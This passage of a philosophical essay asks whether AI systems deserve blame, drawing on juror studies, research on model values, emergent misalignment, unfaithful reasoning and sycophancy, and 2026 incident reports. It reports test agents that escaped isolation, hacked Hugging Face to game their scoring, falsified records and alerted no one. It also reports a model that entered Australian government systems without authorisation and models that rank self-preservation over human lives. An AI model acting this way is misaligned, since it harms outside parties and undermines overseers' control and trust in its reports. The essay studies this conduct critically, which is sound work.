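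These questions mostly concern what an agent did on one occasion, so the answers can supply what Strawson counted as excuses. No question directly addresses whether the agent is exempt from blame. A participant who thinks no car could ever deserve blame can only give the car a very low rating, and a participant who thinks this car did nothing wrong will do the same.

### Four lawsuits about generative AI

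Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the path model in an experiment with 199 American adults recruited online as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four invented lawsuits over an unintended loss of $100,000. Every case involved a victim, a user, an AI system called GenAIZ and the company that had developed and deployed it.

- In the fake-kidnapping case, a fan uses GenAIZ and other software to clone an influencer's voice, and posts recordings of her begging for help. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays a ransom. Nobody can tell which program made that recording.
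- In the weight-loss case, a man gives a friend a diet plan from GenAIZ and adds his own advice to fast. The plan warns people with kidney conditions to see a doctor first. The friend has such a condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital because of the fasting.
- In the manuscript case, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ for feedback. The company trains the system on it, GenAIZ reproduces long passages for other users, and the author loses his book deal.
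- In the data-loss case, a restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website but doesn't mention that a neighbour's shop keeps its files on the same server. To free up space, GenAIZ deletes order and delivery data more than a week old without asking him, and most of what it deletes belongs to the shop.

The jurors first learned what counts as legally relevant fault. An act qualifies only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. The jurors then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.

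Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Jurors did so in about 40 per cent of judgements on the manuscript and 37 per cent on the lost data, but in only 16 per cent on the kidnapping and 10 per cent on the diet. In the kidnapping and diet cases, nothing showed that GenAIZ had contributed to the harm. Jurors blamed the system mostly where it had helped cause the loss, as one would expect from the path model.

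The researchers tested the model only on the three parties that a court could hold liable. It was good at predicting which party would get more fault. When a juror's answers to the model's questions ranked one party above another, that party received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about 58 per cent by chance. The model was much worse at predicting when two parties would get similar shares. Parties with the same answers received similar shares in 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent by chance.

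The jurors' comments show that they understood the AI system's fault differently. One gave GenAIZ 65 per cent in the data-loss case because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it". Although both answers count equally towards the 36 per cent, the first juror's comment would suit an employee who had overstepped, while the second's would suit equipment that someone had set up badly.

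Blaming the system had little to do with thinking of AI as humanlike. The share of fault that jurors gave it had a correlation of only 0.12 with how far they thought the AI systems they personally used could plan and control themselves, and 0.11 with how far they thought those systems could feel pain and pleasure. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero. By contrast, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which collected ratings of 14 AI entities, found that people saw an entity as more of a moral agent if they thought it had more capacity to act or to feel. The two results are compatible because moral agency is a more demanding standard than failure to take reasonable care, so a juror can decide that GenAIZ was careless without thinking that it has an inner life.

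### Where the AI system's share went

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, jurors moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim, although the company might be expected to take over that share, as an employer answers for an employee. That part went to the user alone in 31 of these judgements, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. The researchers call this blame leakage.

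Three jurors in the manuscript case illustrate what could happen. Each began by giving 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI system, which was the company's product. One juror moved the AI system's 15 per cent to the company. Another gave the author 12 per cent, the company 47 and the editor 41, which kept their shares in about the same proportions as before. The third gave the author 25 per cent, the company 30 and the editor 45, so the company had less of the fault than when the AI system had a share.

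In 26 of 95 judgements, after the AI system was removed from the list, jurors shifted more blame to parties other than the company than they would have by keeping the proportions the same. This suggests that many jurors treated the system as a separate party that had left the case rather than as part of the company. However, no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the system still on the list, so some of the shifts may have occurred because jurors changed their minds.

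In a final round, most jurors learned of a legal rule under which a small change in the percentage of fault assigned to someone could greatly change what the victim received. Only 10 of their 258 judgements crossed the threshold at which the payment changed, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of the rule. So the jurors do not seem to have chosen their percentages mainly to get the victim paid.

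### Comparing people with machines

The mock jurors did not judge a human being in GenAIZ's place. Studies that do make the comparison have reached conflicting results.

In 2021 Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer compared how people judged a human, a corporation and an AI-driven robot that all made the same decision. According to Nguyen and colleagues, participants blamed all three to a relatively similar degree, while *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites the study as finding that they blamed the robot less. Both descriptions could be right if the difference was small. According to *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), participants also said that the robot knew harm would occur, and meant this literally rather than figuratively.

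Research on cars is also inconsistent. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the system less than the human. In 2021, Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation they tested.

The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, help to explain how such conflicts arise. In their stories someone hacks into bank accounts, and the researchers varied who gave the instructions and who chose the method. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. The averages were as follows:

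| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to make money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking, and he does | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and he chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

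When an AI and a human do the same thing, people blame the human more. For following an instruction to hack, the human's blame rating was 87 and the AI's was 47. For choosing to hack, the ratings were 94 and 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to depart from its instructions. The AI received more blame than the human in the second story, but the human there only made a careless request, so that result alone doesn't show that people generally blame AI more.

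In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who kept to it, and that the effect was the same for humans and machines. They conclude that people hold machines they perceive as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans. This conclusion doesn't fully account for Carro and Lagnado's results, because the AI in that study got less blame than the human even when it had chosen the method itself.

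The way participants give their answers also affects the results. In a 2024 study, the researcher Joo sometimes described an AI system as having a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that people blamed an AI system more, and the company less, when they saw the system's mind as more humanlike. But Tech Explorist's *The impact of human-like AI on assigning blame in moral situations* explains that the company's blame fell only when participants had to divide blame among the parties, not when they rated each party independently. Evidence that blaming a machine reduces the blame on its maker may therefore depend partly on making participants divide a fixed total of blame, as the mock jurors had to.

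Even when people rate each party independently, their blame for one can depend on how the others are described. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. Adding a negligent developer to the story also reduced the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. In contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

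### Anger and other feelings

A participant who gives a high blame rating might feel resentment or might be judging calmly. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) asked participants directly about their feelings, including anger, contempt, disgust and gratitude.

In their first experiment, 254 people read about a car that could not stop in time. It could stay in its lane and kill two pedestrians, or swerve and kill one. Participants reported more anger at an AI driver than at a human driver, but their levels of contempt, disgust and gratitude did not differ significantly between the two.

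In a second experiment, with 269 people, the car either swerved over a cliff, killing the driver, or stayed in its lane, killing the two pedestrians. When it swerved, participants felt more anger, contempt and disgust towards the AI than towards the human. When it stayed in its lane, they felt less anger and contempt towards the AI, and more gratitude.

The participants' judgments look like reactive attitudes because they follow what each choice would reveal about an agent's regard for others. A man who drives off a cliff to spare two strangers sacrifices himself, whereas an AI sacrifices its passenger. If the man stays in his lane, he kills two people to save himself, but the AI would be protecting its passenger. However, this means the man and the AI were not really doing the same thing. The participants may have been reacting mainly to the man's heroism or selfishness, which a machine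 with nothing to lose cannot show.

The way the researchers measured anger limits what their results can show. Their scale ran from slight to intense, with no option for feeling no anger. They also asked participants to calm themselves for at least 20 seconds beforehand, and told the story in the third person to keep them from becoming too involved. The differences in anger between the human and AI cases in the second experiment were small, accounting for roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the variation. Participants may also have been angry about the death without being angry at whoever caused it.

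In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that mistakes by humans produced stronger negative emotions than mistakes by AI among their 250 participants, whether the mistake was minor or serious. The gap was smaller among people who credited AI with more "experience". If this means the capacity to feel, as it usually does in research on how people perceive minds, the result fits the idea that people react more strongly to beings they think have feelings. But negative emotions include annoyance, which people also feel toward objects they don't think have feelings.

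### The wish to punish

Someone who resents a wrong often wants the wrongdoer punished. In work that Ungless and colleagues review, Gabriel Lima and others found that participants wanted to punish AI systems, which they saw as moderately responsible for harm. But participants were largely unwilling to grant an AI system assets or independence, which Lima's team considered necessary for punishing it (a system that owns nothing would be hard to fine, for example). Participants also doubted that punishment would deter the system or serve as retribution, and thought punishment could only reform it.

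The word "punish" may overstate what these participants had in mind. Wanting a machine punished only so that it will work better next time is very close to wanting it repaired, and a person can want that while taking the objective attitude to the machine.

An older experiment gives better evidence of hostility because acting on it cost the participants money. In 2004 Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra had people play a game in which a computer program awarded them an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own money to leave the computer with less, which suggests that they really were angry. They later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer, so they seem to have recognised that their revenge made little sense.

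Some studies make blame and punishment hard to separate. To measure blame after an accident, Adam Waytz and colleagues included questions about whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the self-driving car "destroyed". A participant might want a dangerous car destroyed just to protect pedestrians, without blaming the car.

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims feeling that nobody has put the matter right. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, fining a developer might not help someone who is angry at a chatbot. Her claim is about victims' feelings, so it could be true even if the chatbot deserved no punishment.

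Much about these feelings was unknown when Ungless and colleagues wrote. They ask whether the public would regard deleting an AI system, or assigning it to other work, as punishment. They also ask whether people would be satisfied by what they want on impulse or by what they endorse on reflection, and whether findings about robots apply to AI systems without bodies. Finally, they ask under what conditions people shift blame from developers to machines, and whether companies could use humanlike design to direct that blame.

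### What a rating records

Participants in experiments who blame an AI may mean only that it caused the harm, as people do when they blame a late frost for a poor apple crop. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, participants gave the AI that chose to hack bank accounts an average of 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame. They gave the AI that only followed orders 62 for causation and 47 for blame, and this wider gap suggests that they did not treat the words as synonyms. But 47 is still a lot of blame for an AI that did what its user told it to do. Some participants may have resented the AI, while others may have thought that its makers should have built it to refuse.

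*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes research suggesting that people explain what an AI system does wrong by how it functions, and shift the blame to its designers. When these people rate an AI as blameworthy, they might mean little more than that it malfunctioned.

Researchers could learn more by asking participants whether they would want an apology from the AI, whether an insincere apology would make matters worse, and whether they could imagine forgiving the AI, since these responses usually accompany resentment. If a participant would be fully satisfied with engineers fixing the fault without telling the AI, they probably did not resent it.

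Reading a story also differs from being wronged. Vignettes specify things that are uncertain in life, such as whether the AI chose its own method or who else was negligent. The student who argued with the Mythos 5 agent's false accounts did not know he was dealing with an AI. Participants in an online study have lost nothing and will never meet the agent again. As Carro and Lagnado acknowledge, their method records what people report, not how they behave.

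### The appeal to actual practice

None of these experiments can show that blaming a machine is fitting, since people can be wrong about what deserves their anger. A follower of Strawson may object that this separates the question of whether people blame machines too sharply from the question of whether that blame is fitting. If ordinary human practice needs no outside justification, an account of responsibility has to start from how people hold one another responsible. On this view, if people come to resent machines as they resent one another, philosophers have no higher standard by which to call them mistaken.

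The objection is right to start with how people blame, since it would be hard to say what blame is otherwise. The experiments show which features people think matter. In the bank stories, for example, blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the method itself. Anyone who holds that this choice makes no difference to responsibility would have to explain why so many people think it does.

But people also criticise and withdraw their reactions, and this is as much a part of the practice of blame as the reactions themselves. The players who spent money to spite a computer later saw that it had lost nothing it cared about. Lima's participants wanted to punish AI but doubted that this would achieve retribution. A Strawsonian who counts the anger as evidence that blame can apply to machines should also count these second thoughts, which tend to be evidence against it.

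An established practice can also be badly mistaken. Ungless and colleagues note that medieval courts put animals on trial. Stedtler and Leventi argue that reactive attitudes cannot support moral practices if they only reflect social rules, and they mention Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck feels guilty about helping his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. His guilt is misplaced, even though it conforms to the practice he grew up with.

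A Strawsonian can answer that Huck could correct his practice from within, because his friendship with Jim had taught him to recognise Jim's claims. This is a good answer for Huck, but it helps less with machines, because people have no comparable history of dealing with them as friends or colleagues to check a new reaction against.

There is not yet much of a practice to appeal to. Strawson placed resentment alongside gratitude, apology and forgiveness in people's actual relationships. Ratings of invented agents capture very little of those relationships, and they change with the wording of the story and the layout of the form. The appeal to practice would be stronger if people regularly demanded apologies from AI systems and cared whether the systems meant them. Even then, people who resented the systems would be attributing ill will to them, and surveying those people could not establish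 whether the systems had any.

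## What tests and incidents show about the motives of AI systems

Studies of an AI system might show whether it bears anyone ill will, which surveys of human opinion cannot do. Researchers have made models choose between outcomes, retrained them, checked their explanations against what changed their answers, and contradicted their correct answers. After a break-in in July 2026, investigators could also read the reasoning that AI agents wrote while attacking a real company.

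### Whether models have stable values

Under Williams's test, whether an agent has an internal reason depends on what it could conclude by deliberating from its motivational set, so the agent needs motives that persist across situations. If rewording a question were enough to reverse a model's preferences, the model would have few such motives to deliberate from.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large language models do have coherent values. They drew pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of the two they would prefer. They then looked for numbers that would predict the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x), which measures how strongly the model favours it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The probability that the model picks x over y is

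P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. If x and y have the same average utility, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as x pulls ahead.

The better these numbers fit a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are, and the fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled. Alarmingly, some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

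Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such values stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices between outcomes, sometimes as a bare question and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest.

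The differences between settings were large in areas that matter for blame, such as human life and self-preservation. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

This counts against treating a model's exact trade-offs as facts about its character. It is weaker evidence that the model has no values, because people also express different priorities in a sermon and in a joke. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Asking the model directly does not reveal its real values either, because the answers to the bare question were among the most unusual of the five sets.

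The exact rates may not matter much for Williams's purposes. A man has an internal reason not to poison a well if he gives other people's lives any serious weight, even if that weight would be slightly different tomorrow. The models' broad preferences for good outcomes over terrible ones held in every setting. If these preferences are motives at all, they are some evidence that a model could reason from a concern for people's lives.

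But a model gives up nothing when it chooses between two sentences. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones, and models' answers may match their actions even less closely. Mythos 5, for example, could often say that an attack would harm real people and then carry it out.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, and a question about whether one would rather save a stranger or a hundred elephants is fairly easy to recognise as one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test record as the more likely test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent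 for people.

### How narrow training can change a model's character

Developers publish descriptions of the character they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes an honest agent that cares about the people it talks to and others its actions affect. OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules on whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. These documents are better evidence of the developers' intentions than of the models' motives. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training is imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as described.

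In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the retrained model produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, the retrained model answered that AI should enslave humans.

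*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the study found no such change when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's program is malicious, while a teacher who writes the same flaw to explain it is not. So the models that did change seem to have learned something like the quality of will that the code would express in a human author, and not just a habit of writing bad code.

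According to Nature Asia, the researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour in others. This is a more cautious claim than that the model learned to be a bad character. How the behaviour spreads is still unclear.

On either explanation, the result somewhat supports judging a model as a whole. If its faults cluster, as human vices often do, then describing it as "malicious" may predict its behaviour better than saying it "writes insecure code". But the retrained model still gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions, so "malicious" would describe it only loosely.

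The result also makes it harder to say whose character people are appraising. If a kind man became cruel within a day because someone had altered his brain, his friends would say "He wasn't himself", which is one of Strawson's temporary exemptions. They would mean that he had departed from his established character. It isn't obvious that the retrained GPT-4o is likewise a distortion of the real one, because the original also owed its good manners to training.

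### Whether the motives are alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned of disaster from advanced AI, expect AI motives to be much stranger than a human villain's. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out the central argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) roughly as follows:

- Current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
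- What such systems most want will be a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
- A superintelligent system will be able to take over the world and get what it most wants.
- So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will bring about such a world.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is unsure about the first step. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which favored humans who passed on their genes but left them wanting other things. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have made early humans want genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. Language models, however, learn what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing before developers train them to be honest and helpful. These concepts are therefore more likely to shape the models' motives,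 though a model could understand them without being motivated by them.

He also thinks pessimists use the evidence one-sidedly. If a chatbot's strange outburst shows that its motives are alien, its good behaviour in new situations should count as evidence that they are not. And when models have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued goals people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown.

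Carlsmith still suspects that people would find what moves these systems very strange if they understood it. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what follows from this strangeness. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably enough for practical use without seeing them as people do. Likewise, a system could follow instructions safely if it reliably rejected opportunities to go rogue, even if peculiar drives led it to do so. But he is alarmed by the prospect of relying on such systems once they are smarter than humans.

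Carlsmith asks what would make AI systems safe, but blame requires something different. Suppose a model refuses to deceive strangers only because certain words trigger an odd aversion. As long as the aversion works, the model may be as safe as an honest one. But if it fails and the model lies to someone, the true answer to the victim's "How could you?" would have nothing to do with her, and she could not appeal to any concern for her that the model had overlooked.

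Blame depends on whether a system could reason from its motives to seeing the point of the complaint, and strange motives do not by themselves rule this out. Williams's indifferent husband is a hard case although he is entirely human, and a system with a hundred unfamiliar drives might also have some concern for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that AI motives are alien without settling whether blame applies. Carlsmith could also be right that many of them look familiar without settling it, because vanity and greed are familiar too.

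### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

One way to investigate an AI system's motives is to ask it for its reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether such answers are reliable in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

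Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The result comes from a developer, Anthropic, but this is less of a concern than usual because the result reflects badly on its own model.

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. We still hold people answerable for what they do when they misreport their reasons in this way. So an unfaithful explanation does not by itself show that an AI system is exempt from blame.

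A model's statement that it acted out of concern for someone is weak evidence of its motive, because the statement may have had little to do with the act. Even the link between a model's step-by-step reasoning and its choice depends on the setting. Trhlik and colleagues found that models settled on a choice about halfway through their reasoning when writing a news article, but not until the final third when writing a video script or answering the question on its own.

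Answerability arguably depends more on what happens after the explanation. Suppose a manager tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience, and he shows her that he has ten years of it. If she reconsiders, the reason she gave had some influence on her decision, even if prejudice influenced her at first. If she just finds another reason, the first one probably had no influence. A tester could do the same with a model by removing the reason it gave and seeing whether its conduct changed. This would not reveal everything that influenced the model, but it would show whether giving it reasons has any effect.

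### How models respond to reproach

Such a test works only if the model changes its position because of the content of a criticism, and not merely because it was criticised. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then contradicted their answers. It counted any change of answer under this pressure as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases. They went from wrong to right in about 44 per cent of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15 per cent.

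The two percentages depend partly on how often the models' first answers were right, since a model can abandon a correct answer only if it gave one. They may therefore not show that the models responded mainly to the truth. Objections with citations, which the researchers had made up, were the most successful at getting models to abandon correct answers. Deferring to an apparent authority is sometimes sensible, and a junior doctor might do it too.

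Training probably explains some of this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said the company had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. A model that learns from approval resembles the hypothetical agent that wants only to please whoever scores its work. Such a model at first seems an ideal target for proleptic blame, because it responds to disapproval immediately.

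The model gives way too easily when someone complains. If the man who barged into his colleague's office would have apologised just as readily for knocking, his apology would show only that he knew she was displeased. Likewise, a model that gives way whether or not it was wrong has at best gained a reason to placate the person complaining.

These experiments tested models on arithmetic and symptoms, but a model might be harder to sway about whether it had wronged someone. Researchers could accuse models of both real and invented lies and compare the apologies. If a model apologised only for the real lies, its apologies would at least depend on what it had done.

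An AI system's apologies will be hard to interpret, because developers decide how a model should express contrition. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to take ownership of its mistakes without anxiety or self-flagellation. Shoemaker thinks that angry blame seeks remorse, but a model trained to apologise calmly will sound the same whether it feels no remorse or feels remorse and has learned not to express it.

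### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

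Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, but they still wanted a passing score. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in finding out how the test was scored, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many agents had more than one motive, but learning about the scoring was the main one for about 60.

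None of these motives involves malice towards Hugging Face. The company's interests seem to have mattered little to most of the agents. Their attitude resembles that of Talbert's robber, who wants a beer and doesn't mind hurting the shopkeeper. Unlike the robber, many of the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Another decided against an action that might have shut down the company's machines, but kept looking around its systems.

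Such scruples rarely limited what the agents did. One noted that the attack was out of bounds and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People often make the same excuse, which supports Carlsmith's observation about recognisable goals. But a model trained on human writing would probably produce familiar excuses whatever caused it to act.

METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some thought reporting the problem was not their task, and others saw no way to report it and did not look for one.

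The agents also put pressure on one another. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, and then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was unlikely to pass anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and decided to run the experiment, though it is unclear whether it did.

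The reproach appealed to a reason and appeared to work, but nobody can tell whether that appeal persuaded the first agent, because the second also argued that the first had nothing to lose. If the agent's talk of fairness was sincere, it was fairness towards other agents that were trying to cheat. Similarly, a gang member who keeps his word to the gang may fully understand what a promise is, yet show no regard for the people the gang robs.

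In another exchange, an agent considered emailing an outside researcher to ask for access to some data, wondered whether this would be manipulative, and asked the other agents for permission. One refused, saying the email would be unwanted contact or an attempt to trick someone, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents were using computer systems they had no right to use, so their scruples about a polite email are odd. Someone who cared about the researcher would presumably have minded the hacking more. People's scruples are inconsistent too, but seldom in quite this way. The agents' training may have given them a firm rule against tricking people and a weaker one against breaking into computers, in which case their conduct would look more like the result of uneven rules than of concern for anyone.

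The agents' interest in their scores is consistent with their seeking approval, but an agent can want a high score without wanting anyone's respect. Many of the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they worked hard to deceive it. They seldom reasoned about deceiving humans. If they wanted only the score, they would not care about anyone's good opinion, and disapproval would matter to them only when it threatened the score.

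These records support only limited conclusions about the agents' motives. METR relied on AI models to sort the motives and did not have time to check the results in detail. It also could not question the main model involved. OpenAI supplied the records, chose the period METR investigated and could remove confidential material, although METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The agents' reasoning may also have misrepresented their motives, as in Anthropic's experiment. In one respect, though, the reasoning is better evidence than an answer to a questionnaire, because the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but not their reasoning, as if they expected nobody to read it.

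The investigation did not cover how training produced these motives. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to look into this after serious incidents, preferably with independent researchers. Until they do, it will be hard to tell whether the agents were indifferent to Hugging Face or had some concern for it but let the pursuit of a score override it.

### OpenAI's apology in Australia

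OpenAI reviewed its other tests after the Hugging Face attack and found that one of its models had also entered Australian government systems. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* explains that the model's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government system without authorisation. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

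The apparent motive is again ordinary. The model was looking for information and did not stop at a barrier. Its behaviour fits a single-minded interest in the task, a wish to please whoever had set it, or a failure to see that the barrier was there for a reason. Without access to its reasoning, outsiders have even less evidence of its motive than they had for the Hugging Face agents.

The public blame went to OpenAI, even though the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) calls the agents "rogue". On 6 October 2026 the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he began with an apology and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He described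 new measures, including immediately notifying anyone affected by a breach, and said OpenAI would support laws requiring companies to report such incidents.

This does not show that the model was exempt from blame. An inquiry needs someone who can make commitments and keep them, so it would have called the company whatever the model was like. Kwon also apologised for something other than what the model did. OpenAI learned of the 18 June breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. If OpenAI had reported the breach on the day it found out, Australians would have had less reason to resent the company, but what the model did in June would have been the same.
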